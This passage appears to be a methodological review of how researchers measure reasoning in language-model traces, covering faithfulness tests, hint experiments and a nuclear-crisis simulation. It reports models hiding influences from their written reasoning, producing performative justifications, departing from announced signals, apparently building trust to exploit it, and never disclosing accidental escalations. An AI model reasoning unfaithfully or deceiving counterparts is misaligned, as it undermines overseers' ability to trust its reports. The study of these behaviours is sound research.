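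The evidence for this is thin. The regression has more than 70 features, many of which overlap, for only 500 responses, so individual coefficients could change a good deal in another sample. Li and colleagues report neither intervals nor prediction accuracy on new responses. The regression also does not control for problem difficulty.

Chen and colleagues found that, for Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA, wrong answers were more common in traces that evaluated the same information repeatedly, and right answers were more common in traces that checked whether a method applied to the problem. To test whether these habits affected the answers, they had the smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own traces, add or remove steps according to these findings, and expand the summaries into full traces again. The models then answered using the new traces.

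Accuracy rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models. Qwen3-1.7B did worse than with its original traces, because summarising alone had already lowered its accuracy. Chen and colleagues also expanded unedited summaries, which produced fewer correct answers than the edited ones, so summarising did not cause the gain. But any extra thought about the question might have helped as much as the edits did. A comparison with irrelevant or randomly chosen edits could test this.

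### Steps that the trace leaves out

A sequence of labels shows the order of steps, but not whether one depended on another. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to recover these dependencies as a graph, using a language model to help extract the claims in a trace and the links between them. Such a graph could distinguish the two sentences about the right-angled triangle, but it can only link claims that are written in the trace.

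*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests how well models count the items in a prompt, and it shows how much may be missing from their visible reasoning. In 434 of 697 incorrect traces (62%), the model's answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces mention counting but contain no arithmetic, and others contradict the answer or break off. In still others, the number appears before any counting starts and the rest of the trace confirms it, as in the second solution of x² − x − 6 = 0. The study also found this mismatch in correct traces.

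ThinkARM might correctly label the steps of such a trace as Implement and then Verify, and still miss the step that produced the number. Missing labels are ambiguous for the same reason. A trace without a Verify sentence may come from a model that never checked its result, or from one that got the right result by a process it did not write down.

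## Whether the written reasoning bears on the answer

A model might have given the same answer without writing any of the plans or checks in its trace. If so, a researcher could label them all correctly and still learn nothing about how the model decides. Only premise 3, that the written act bears on the answer or action, rules this out. Researchers who test this premise use the term "faithfulness", which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as how closely the written steps correspond to the model's actual reasoning mechanisms.

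Written reasoning can be unfaithful because it doesn't influence the answer, or because it leaves out something that does. For example, a model may need its written arithmetic to reach a result but not mention that a remark in the prompt made it favour that result. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023 that the newer tests build on. Turpin and colleagues showed that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalise it. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

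### Stopping a trace early

Like Hwang and colleagues in their study of "wait", Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces short and ask the model for its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, they do this after every sentence, starting before the model has done any reasoning. If the first answer matches the final one and the answer never changes in between, the reasoning did not change the model's choice.

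Some answers change for a sentence or two and then change back, so Datta and colleagues also calculate smoothed figures that ignore these brief changes. The table shows the smoothed share of cases in which the answer changed at least once.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 26.9% | 36.4% |
| Problems with a numeric answer | 76.5% | 62.5% | 85.4% |
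| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 0% | 3.9% |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B changes its answer in only 32% of cases. The rate ranges from 1% to 77% across the four tasks, so the average depends mostly on how many examples of each task the researchers included. Weighting the tasks equally would raise it to 37%.

In the last row, Qwen3-4B wrote a trace before choosing a tool, but in 98.8% of cases it would have chosen the same tool without one. A study of agents that counted planning words in these traces would measure text that had almost no effect on the choice.

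Even when the answer does change, much of the text comes too late to affect it. On numeric problems, 52% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning tokens came after the last change. This figure seems to cover only traces with at least one change. On three harder tests, including the AIME 2026 competition, the share was between 32% and 67%. Researchers who count words could therefore split each trace at the last change and count the two parts separately. If most of the "risk" words come after the last change, they are more likely to be part of a justification than part of the decision.

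The test records which answer the model gives but not how confident the model is. If the probability of option B rises from 40% to 95% during the trace, the test registers no change. With four options, a random guess will also match the final answer about a quarter of the time. Some reasoning that seems to have no effect may therefore have turned a guess into a well-founded answer.

### Checking after a first answer

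Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep writing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what this extra text achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five mathematics tests and used a language model to find every line that contains a candidate answer. Human checkers reviewed 426 of these candidates and accepted 94%. Kang and colleagues treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection and compared the two answers.

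In over 90% of reflections, the model kept its answer, right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so a high count of checking words may indicate an easy problem.

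These percentages understate the effect of reflection because most first answers are already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% for full traces. Reflection therefore cut the error rate by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. On AIME 2025, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

A check that confirms an answer still bears on it if the model would have changed the answer after a failed check. A test that inserts errors, like Kou and colleagues', can distinguish such a check from one that would never change the answer, but Kang and colleagues' comparison can't.

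To test the effect of reflections in training data, they also fine-tuned two models on traces cut after the first, second, and up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the traces with the most reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points more than training on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for 0.3. Varying the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all made no consistent difference.

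The more accurate of these models use more checking words, but nearly all of their advantage was there before the first check. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces exposed the models to more ways of solving a problem. A researcher who only counted checking words might conclude instead that the checks catch errors.

### Comparing the text with internal probes

The early-stopping test interrupts the model, which may make it behave unusually. A probe avoids this. It is a small classifier that makes predictions from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer and applied them throughout its reasoning trace. For comparison, they also forced early answers and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

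On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to R1's final answer before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

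On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast accuracy improved over the trace for the probe, which reads activations, and for Gemini, which reads the text. A difference of 0 means that they improved at the same pace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the probe and Gemini improved at clearly different rates even on the harder questions. Gemini could also decline to name an answer, so some of the gap may reflect how readily it answered.

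The same study gives some support to counts of revision markers. Gemini labelled the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These turns occurred in 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU-Redux traces, but in only 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. According to the abstract, turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The measured difference is smaller than this wording suggests, since turns were still 44% as frequent in the consistently confident traces as in ordinary ones.

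Some reconsiderations in the text clearly coincide with an internal change. On a question about Python 3, the probe's prediction was at first the answer correct for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1's text began to discuss the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. But Boppana and colleagues found no general rule about timing. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the length of the window.

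A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model uses it. The forced answers help address this gap because the model itself produces them. Together, the two methods make it hard to argue that R1 works out easy answers in its text.

Comparisons between models need particular care. Boppana and colleagues found that the answers of smaller models distilled from R1 were harder to predict at the start of a trace, and that these models' text lagged less behind the probe. Even if two models write the same number of checks on the same questions, the checks may matter more to the smaller model's answers.

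### Problems that need the writing

A language model performs a fixed number of computing steps for each token. If a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model has to spread them over several tokens, and it can store intermediate results in the text. On such problems, some of the writing has to contribute to the answer. This fits the results for GPQA-Diamond and for the numeric problems on which Qwen3-4B changed its answer 77% of the time.

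Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that more extensive reasoning helped models draw conclusions from evidence more than it helped them gather it. In their game, a player presses one of four buttons in each of 2 to 15 rounds and sees red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and at the end the player has to name that button. A player can fail by gathering poor evidence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from it. In eight models, more extensive reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor evidence by 3.0.

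The length of the reasoning was a poor guide to how much it helped. With extensive reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose which buttons to press and 2,000 to 5,000 to make the final decision, but the final decision benefited more.

Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for tasks that the model fails when it can't write out its reasoning. Researchers can easily check whether a task is of this kind by running it with reasoning switched off. A large drop in performance shows that the trace as a whole matters, but not that the words in a particular dictionary do, because the model may depend on the calculations in it and hardly at all on the sentences in which it weighs risks.

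### Planted hints

The experiments so far test whether the text influences the answer. Planting a hint tests whether the text leaves out an influence. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher looks for it in the trace:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

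Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint in a 2025 experiment. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, which produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces and found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

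Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for R1, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have been different, and the judge may have been more lenient. A faithfulness rate therefore applies to a particular model, set of hints and scoring method, and researchers can't assume it holds for a new task. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of the changes in answer may have been due to chance.

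Young then searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words like "professor". On average, 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers contained such words. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Researchers who have only the visible answer, even one that includes a rationale, may miss influences that the trace reveals.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in different ways. One method searches for 38 keyword patterns, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and three LLM judges then assess the traces that match none of them. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the model relied on the hint as a reason for its answer.

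| Hint | Keywords, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata in the prompt gives C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

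For the professor hint, the first method found an acknowledgement in 1,978 traces, and Claude agreed on 1,095 of them. If Claude is right, the first method's precision is only 55%. A model can write "The professor says C, but let me work it out myself", produce a faulty argument for C, and answer C. This trace contains the word "professor", but the model does not give the professor's opinion as its reason.

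The method also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the first method and seventh with the second, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

Young attributes the gap mainly to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. This is plausible, but the published keyword rates are inconsistent. The rates for the five hints imply an overall rate of about 82% for keywords alone, but Young reports 74.4%, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the keywords and how much from the three judges. Young also did not compare either method with human labels, so Claude's verdicts have not been shown to be accurate.

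### Ethical words and nuclear weapons

A dictionary works almost perfectly in *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the strategy game Civilization V. The researchers took 130 tense moments from games between language models and had 13 models replay the next decision. One of the model's settings controls nuclear weapons. At 0 it forbids their use, and at 100 it always authorises them when the tactical conditions are right. The game's own software then decides whether to launch.

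Their dictionary for ethical reasoning is the stems "ethic", "moral" and "indiscrimin" and the phrase "war crime". In a check of 200 traces with these terms and 200 without, 99.5% of the first group and 1% of the second contained explicit ethical reasoning. Premise 2 is unlikely to be more secure for any other word count.

Ethical words appeared in less than 1% of the models' traces unless the prompt told the model to consider the ethical impact and described the harm that nuclear weapons do. With this instruction alone, the share rose to 29%, and the nuclear setting fell by an average of 9.5 points. The results varied widely between models. Gemma-4 wrote about ethics when prompted, but its nuclear setting barely changed, so even an accurate count of its ethical reasoning would be a poor guide to its decisions.

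Across all models, ethical words were associated with lower settings. When Chen and colleagues added the presence of these words to their statistical model, most of the instruction's apparent effect disappeared. We would expect this if the instruction works by making models reason about ethics, but equally if it lowers the setting directly and also makes models repeat its vocabulary. The experiment establishes the effect of the instruction but not that of the words, because the researchers assigned the instruction while the models generated the words.

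Chen and colleagues also examined 880 traces that all contained ethical words, so checking only whether such words occur would give every trace the same score. Traces that treated the ethical instruction as an order or a constraint were associated with lower nuclear settings, while those that merely acknowledged it were not. Traces that described the situation as critical were associated with higher settings.

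The study also contains an unplanned version of the hint test. Each prompt included the written reasons for earlier decisions, often by a different model. Removing these reasons lowered the nuclear setting by an average of 7.1 points, so they influenced the decisions. But among the 880 traces, only about 6% of those whose prompts included the earlier reasons cited them. A topic model fitted to the traces would probably give this influence little or no weight.

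### Predicting a decision and explaining it

Researchers can still describe how models write even if the written reasoning is unfaithful. They can also use it to predict actions, since a word can be a reliable sign of an action for any reason. Young cites a 2025 argument by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that traces can be useful for monitoring if they correlate with dangerous behaviour, even if they do not mirror the model's computation. Explaining an action requires the stronger claim that the model acted as it did because of what the words express.

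In an invented example, a model handles 1,000 refund requests for a shop. Half of the customers have a receipt. A researcher counts the word "fraud" in the model's reasoning traces.

| Customer | Trace contains "fraud" | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No receipt | Yes | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| No receipt | No | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Receipt | Yes | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Receipt | No | 400 | 40 (10%) |

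The model refuses 74% of the requests with "fraud" in the trace (370 of 500) and 26% of those without it (130 of 500), so the word is a useful predictor of refusal.

But suppose the word "fraud" has no effect, and the missing receipt causes both the word and the refusal. The model refuses 90% of customers without a receipt and 10% of those with one, whether or not it writes "fraud". "The model refuses because it suspects fraud" would then be a false explanation of a real correlation. If the shop told the model to avoid the word, the model would refuse as many customers as before, but people could no longer use the word to predict refusals.

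The table shows this only because the researcher thought of receipts. With real traces, the common cause may be something nobody recorded. Comparing stated intentions with later actions, as researchers can do in a simulated nuclear crisis, has the same limit. Agreement shows that the stated intentions predict the actions, but a common cause could produce both.

To test the explanation, the researcher has to change the reasoning text and keep the request the same. One way is to cut a trace just before the sentence about fraud, have the model continue many times from that sentence and many times from a neutral one, and compare how often it refuses. Boppana and colleagues warn that this kind of resampling can require too much compute with very large models or long traces. The model may also express the same suspicion in other words a few sentences later, just as some models kept checking their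 work in other words when "wait" was banned. The researcher would therefore have to read some of the continuations to know whether the edit removed the suspicion or only changed how the model worded it.

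## How to validate a measure, worked through on a nuclear-crisis simulation

A measure is valid to the extent that it tracks what it is said to measure. Political scientists faced this problem long before language models wrote reasoning text. Grimmer and Stewart argue in *Text as Data* (2013) that no automated method is best for every collection of texts, so researchers have to validate a method each time they use it. One of their examples is a general dictionary of negative words that other researchers had applied to company reports. It includes "tax", "cost" and "cancer", which often don't signal bad news in such reports.

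Five checks are useful for reasoning text.

| Check | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between coders | Has two people or programs label the same texts independently | Two readers mark every rationale that presents unpredictability as a strategy |
| Agreement with human labels | Compares an automatic measure with the labels of careful readers | People read 200 texts that a keyword search has already scored |
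| Prediction of recorded behaviour | Tests whether the measure goes with choices that a log records separately | Players who praise unpredictability should do what they announced less often |
| Response to an intervention | Changes something that ought to move the measure | An arithmetic error, inserted into a solution, should make "wait" more likely |
| Replication on new tasks | Applies the same rules to other tasks | Counting "wait" on tests that the first analysis did not use |

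For the last check, Kou and colleagues counted "wait" on five more tests. In OLMo-3's RL-Zero version, reinforcement learning raised the rate on all five, so the direction of the change replicated, but its size depended on the task. The rate rose 3.7-fold on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens, but only about 1.5-fold on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

### Cohen's kappa

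Suppose two readers independently decide whether each of 100 rationales presents unpredictability as a strategy. The numbers are invented.

| | Reader 2: yes | Reader 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: yes | 15 | 5 |
| Reader 1: no | 5 | 75 |

The readers agree on 90 of the 100 rationales. But each of them says yes to 20 and no to 80, so if they had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the readers achieved:

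κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. If each reader said yes to only five of 100 rationales, and never to the same one, they would still agree on 90%. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be −0.05.

If careful readers get a low kappa, they disagree about what counts as an instance of the concept, and no program can label it correctly either. A high kappa is harder to interpret, because the readers may agree on the wrong thing.

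### Agreement without validity

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. They prompted the models to give their reasoning and then a one-letter move, which produced nearly 32,000 short rationales. Two language models reportedly coded 3,194 of these with a kappa of 0.79.

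Such a figure shows that the two coders applied the categories consistently, but not that the categories capture how the models chose their moves. In one rationale, Google's Gemini writes that there is "a 25% chance the game ends after each round" and that it should therefore maximise its points in the short term. Competent coders would agree that this is reasoning about the time horizon. But the 25% comes from the prompt, and Gemini may have defected for another reason.

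Payne and Alloui-Cros claim that the reasoning is "instrumental" to the decisions. They argue that memory alone could not have supplied the moves, because the models met opponents and uncertain match lengths that the research literature does not cover. If that is right, the models must have worked something out for each match. Premise 3 also requires that they did so in the written rationale, which does not follow.

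Two language models may also share a bias because they learned from similar text. Human labels can reveal this. One of the LLM judges used by Kou and colleagues reversed the trend in revisions that people had labelled, and they advise caution with any measure of revision that depends on an LLM judge.

A judge can agree with people on most texts and still get a trend wrong. As an invented example, suppose we take 100 passages that contain "wait" from each checkpoint.

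| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine revisions according to people | 60 | 45 |
| Genuine revisions according to the judge | 58 | 65 |
| Passages on which people and the judge agree | 90 | 76 |

Over all 200 passages, the judge agrees with people on 83%, and kappa is 0.66. But the human labels show a fall from 60 to 45, while the judge's labels show a rise from 58 to 65. This could happen if the late checkpoint often wrote "Wait" before restating a correct value, and the judge wrongly labeled these restatements as revisions. A single kappa for the whole corpus would hide this problem, so the researcher needs human labels for each checkpoint or model in the comparison.

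### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, collected a much richer set of texts. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words, or roughly 1,200 per player per turn. (His article *Shall we play a game?* (2026) puts the total at 760,000.)

Each turn, both players simultaneously choose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models receive only descriptions of the options, not the point values used in the analysis, which range from −95 to 1,000. For example, a full-scale conventional assault is worth 80 points, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target is worth 450. Each player also announces a move, called a signal, which may differ from the move it makes.

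Payne describes the models' strategic personalities, calling Claude "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde", and Gemini "the madman". Part of the evidence is a count of concepts from the work of Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the uses of threats, commitments and apparent irrationality.

| Concept | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% of games | 62% of games | 71% of games |
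| References to credibility | 9.2 per game | 4.1 per game | 6.8 per game |
| "Unpredictable" as strategy | 14% of turns | 0% of turns | 29% of turns |

Gemini appears to value unpredictability about twice as often as Claude, and GPT-5.2 not at all. The paper has enough other material to check this conclusion closely.

### What the counts cover

Payne does not state the matching rules for these counts or which parts of the text they cover. A program may have searched for keywords, or a person or a language model may have judged each passage. The simulation's code is public, and a critical Substack post by skyresearch, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, describes it as two game scripts, six configuration files and a file of scenarios. The post mentions no script that counts concepts, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the post is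 mainly about the game's design and gets some of the numbers of games wrong.

Without the rules, it is unclear whether the third row counts mentions of unpredictability or uses of it as a strategy. The quotation marks around "unpredictable" suggest a keyword, but "as strategy" suggests a judgement. The paper quotes one passage that a narrow rule would miss. After an accidental escalation, GPT-5.2 wrote that the accident "provides a 'madman' window" because the other side might now believe it would escalate "unpredictably". This is a clear case of unpredictability as a strategy. A figure of 0% doesn't mean that the idea never came up, because GPT-5.2 played about 280 turns and a single case would be 0.4%, which rounds to zero.

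The percentages of games also seem to use different denominators for different models, though the effect is small. The paper credits each model with 14 games, but this counts a model's game against itself twice, so each model played 13 different games. Claude's 85% and GPT-5.2's 62% match 11 and 8 games out of 13, but no whole number out of 14. Gemini's 71% matches 10 games out of 14, but no whole number out of 13.

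Counting credibility references per game favours GPT-5.2, because its games were longer. Dividing by the paper's approximate numbers of turns gives 0.68 references per turn for Claude, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT-5.2. Claude's rate is 2.2 times GPT-5.2's per game and 3.3 times per turn. All three models average less than one reference per turn, although the prompt asked them to assess the opponent's credibility every turn. Either the count leaves out much of the relevant text, or the models often gave the assessment in other words.

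Payne has published the full results and the code, so another researcher could write explicit rules, have two readers test them on a few hundred turns from each model, and count again.

### What the prompt asked for

Premise 1 holds only in a limited form, because the text consists of requested rationales. The models wrote it in three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, they assess the opponent's credibility and their own ability to forecast, to judge credibility and to reason about their own reasoning. They also assess how well the opponent does these things.
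2. In the forecast phase, they predict the opponent's next move and explain the prediction.
3. In the decision phase, they choose a signal and an action, explain how the action relates to the forecast, and give a private rationale.

According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), this structure made it possible to analyse deception, credibility management and self-awareness in detail. It also guarantees that the text will contain many statements about credibility and self-awareness. Payne writes that the models make these assessments "unprompted", but his appendix shows that the models are asked for them in the reflection phase. As with other required headings, only differences in what the models write in that phase are informative.

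One instruction requires a model to "explain risk acceptance given the stakes" if its action is at or above the level it predicts for its opponent. In a passage that Payne quotes from a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 writes that the "risk acceptance is high but rational under existential stakes". Turns with aggressive moves would therefore very likely score higher on a dictionary of risk words, even if weighing risks had no influence on any move. The dictionary would then pass the check against recorded behaviour because of the prompt.

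### A leader described as unpredictable

The word "unpredictable" comes from the prompt too. The profile for Premier Beta, one of the two leaders, lists "unpredictable" as his first trait, mentions behaviour "that keeps adversaries guessing", and gives his decision style as "intuitive with bravado". The other leader, President Alpha, is cautious and deliberative.

The examples in the paper closely echo this profile. In the first turn of one game, Claude, playing Beta, wrote that "my unpredictable reputation" would "keep them guessing". Nobody had made a move yet, so the reputation can only have come from the profile. In the first turn of another game, Gemini described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the briefing called Beta unpredictable.

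He also answers the objection that the briefing shaped the results, noting that all three models played both leaders and differed from one another in the same ways whichever side they took. The word counts offer some support. GPT-5.2 received the same profile but hardly ever presented unpredictability as a strategy, so the profile alone does not produce such text in every model.

The difference between Claude and Gemini is less certain, because the paper does not break the counts down by leader. Suppose both models wrote about unpredictability as a strategy in 35% of their turns as Beta and 3% of their turns as Alpha. If Gemini had spent 80% of its turns as Beta and Claude 35%, their overall rates would be 29% and 14%, as in the table. These figures are invented, and the real split of turns may well have been more even. A breakdown by leader would show whether the two models differed when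 playing the same leader.

A stronger test would be to describe Beta as "patient" and "methodical" in half of the games and leave everything else unchanged. If Gemini still wrote that its unpredictability was an asset, the idea would come from the model itself. If those passages disappeared, the count would mostly measure how readily a model adopts the character in its briefing.

A second finding has the same weakness. In two of the seven scenarios, a rising power challenges a declining one. Payne reports that the models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity in 100% of these games, and takes this as strong support for power transition theory. His example is the phrase "this opportunity may not come again". But in one of the quoted rationales, Claude attributes this phrase to the scenario, writing that "the scenario explicitly states" it. The phrase doesn't appear in the scenario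 texts that the paper prints, so a reader who checked only those would think the model came up with it.

### Different games for different models

Premise 4 is also in doubt, because the models did not play the same mix of games. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run for 40. Claude played in 8 open-ended games and 6 with a deadline, GPT-5.2 in 6 open-ended games and 8 with a deadline, and Gemini in 4 and 10.

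This matters most for GPT-5.2, whose actions averaged 78 points in open-ended games and 200 in games with a deadline. If every game counts equally, GPT-5.2 would average 130 points with Claude's mix of the two and 165 with Gemini's. Its vocabulary probably also differed between the two kinds of game.

Measuring a behavior as a share of turns gives long games extra weight. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Because GPT-5.2 played both sides, this one game supplies about 80 of the model's 280 turns. Any confidence interval for the counts should come from resampling whole games, and with 13 games per model it will be wide.

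### Signals and actions

The simulation records signals and actions separately, and these records provide evidence about unpredictability without counting words. The next table compares each action with the signal for the same turn.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action within 50 points of the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action higher by 50 points or more | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
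| Action lower by 50 points or more | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

Gemini departs from its signals more often than the other two models, and about equally often in both directions. Its rate is 22 percentage points higher than Claude's, which is more than four times the standard error if the turns are independent. Claude's and GPT-5.2's rates differ by less than 4 points, which is within the standard error.

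The word counts therefore partly fit the behaviour. The model that writes most about unpredictability is also the least consistent. But the word counts separate Claude (14%) from GPT-5.2 (0%), while their match rates are nearly the same. With only three models, two unrelated measures would also rank them in the same order one time in six. A comparison of turns within one model would be more convincing, and the published results should make it possible to test whether Gemini departs further from its signals when it has just written that unpredictability is an asset. The results also contain every forecast, so a researcher could measure unpredictability directly, by how badly opponents predicted each model.

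### Problems in the record of actions

Recorded behaviour needs checking too. To show how GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, Payne prints three late turns from a game against Gemini.

| Turn | Signal | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 1,000 |

In the last row, GPT-5.2 chose an action worth 725 points, exactly as it had signalled. The row looks like a surprise attack because an accident turned that choice into all-out nuclear war. The simulation includes random accidents that replace a nuclear action with a more extreme one. The only gap between signal and action that GPT-5.2 chose is in turn 18, when it did less than it had signalled.

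The accident also makes GPT-5.2's rationale look much less faithful than it was. GPT-5.2 called its action "strictly limited to military targets", which is a reasonable description of the series of tactical strikes it chose. A footnote in the paper, however, says that it chose strategic nuclear war while describing it as limited. Accidents occurred in 46 turns, and the paper does not say whether the match rates use the chosen actions or the final ones.

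Payne also concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it later. Claude matched its signals in 84% of turns with actions below 200 points. It exceeded them in 70% of turns with actions between 200 and 500 points, and in 60% of turns with actions above 500. Two features of the analysis could produce some of this pattern.

The first problem is that the scale's steps are unevenly spaced. If the 50-point rule applies here too, a model that announces diplomatic protests (3 points) and then sends troops across the border (50 points) counts as matching its signal, because the two actions are 47 points apart, even though it moved five steps up the ladder. Among the nuclear options, neighbouring steps are 50 to 150 points apart, so a deviation of one step can count as a mismatch. Counting steps instead of points would avoid this.

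The second is that the analysis sorts turns by the action. Few signals can rank above an action near the top of the ladder, so most mismatches there have to be actions that exceed the signal. An opponent would want to know how often an announcement of conventional war preceded a nuclear strike, and to find that out the researcher has to sort the turns by the signal.

Whether the gaps amount to deception depends on what the opponent sees before acting. According to one appendix, signals let players communicate within a turn, but according to another, neither player sees the other's signal until both have acted. If the second is correct, a false signal can't mislead the opponent about the current move and can only affect a player's reputation in later turns.

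### Which conclusions rest on what

| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| No model ever made a concession | Actions: none of about 650 choices was below "Return to Start Line" |
| GPT-5.2 is more aggressive in games with a deadline | Actions: an average of 200 points compared with 78 |
| The deadline is the reason | A comparison of different scenarios |
| Gemini often does something other than it announces | Signals and actions |
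| Gemini does so deliberately, to seem unpredictable | Wording, some of which comes from Beta's profile |
| Claude builds trust in order to exploit it | Signals and actions for the pattern, wording for the purpose |
| The models see nuclear weapons as ordinary tools | Actions for the readiness to use them, wording for the attitude |

The finding about concessions is the most secure, since it needs no interpretation of text and has no exceptions. The finding about deadlines is less certain than the difference in average actions suggests. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its 4 open-ended games and 6 of its 8 games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a contrast this strong in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also differ in content from the open-ended ones, as Payne notes. In one, the models read that success requires "decisive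 nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered".

The last row of the table depends partly on another instruction. In nick238's Hacker News thread *Shall we play a game?*, a commenter quotes a line from the game's public code, according to which nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". If the quotation is accurate, a model that discusses nuclear weapons as strategic tools may be repeating its instructions. The actions remain significant, because at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. But we would need to run the games without that line to learn how much of this readiness is the model's own.

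Some of the text is itself behaviour, such as the public statement each model makes every turn, which its opponent can read later. Payne reports that no model ever told its opponent that an accidental escalation had been unintended, although the prompt invited the models to consider doing so. This conclusion is based on wording, but it doesn't depend on premise 3, because publishing the statement is the behaviour being studied. It requires only a reliable search for such admissions, however they were worded.

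### The case for reading the rationales

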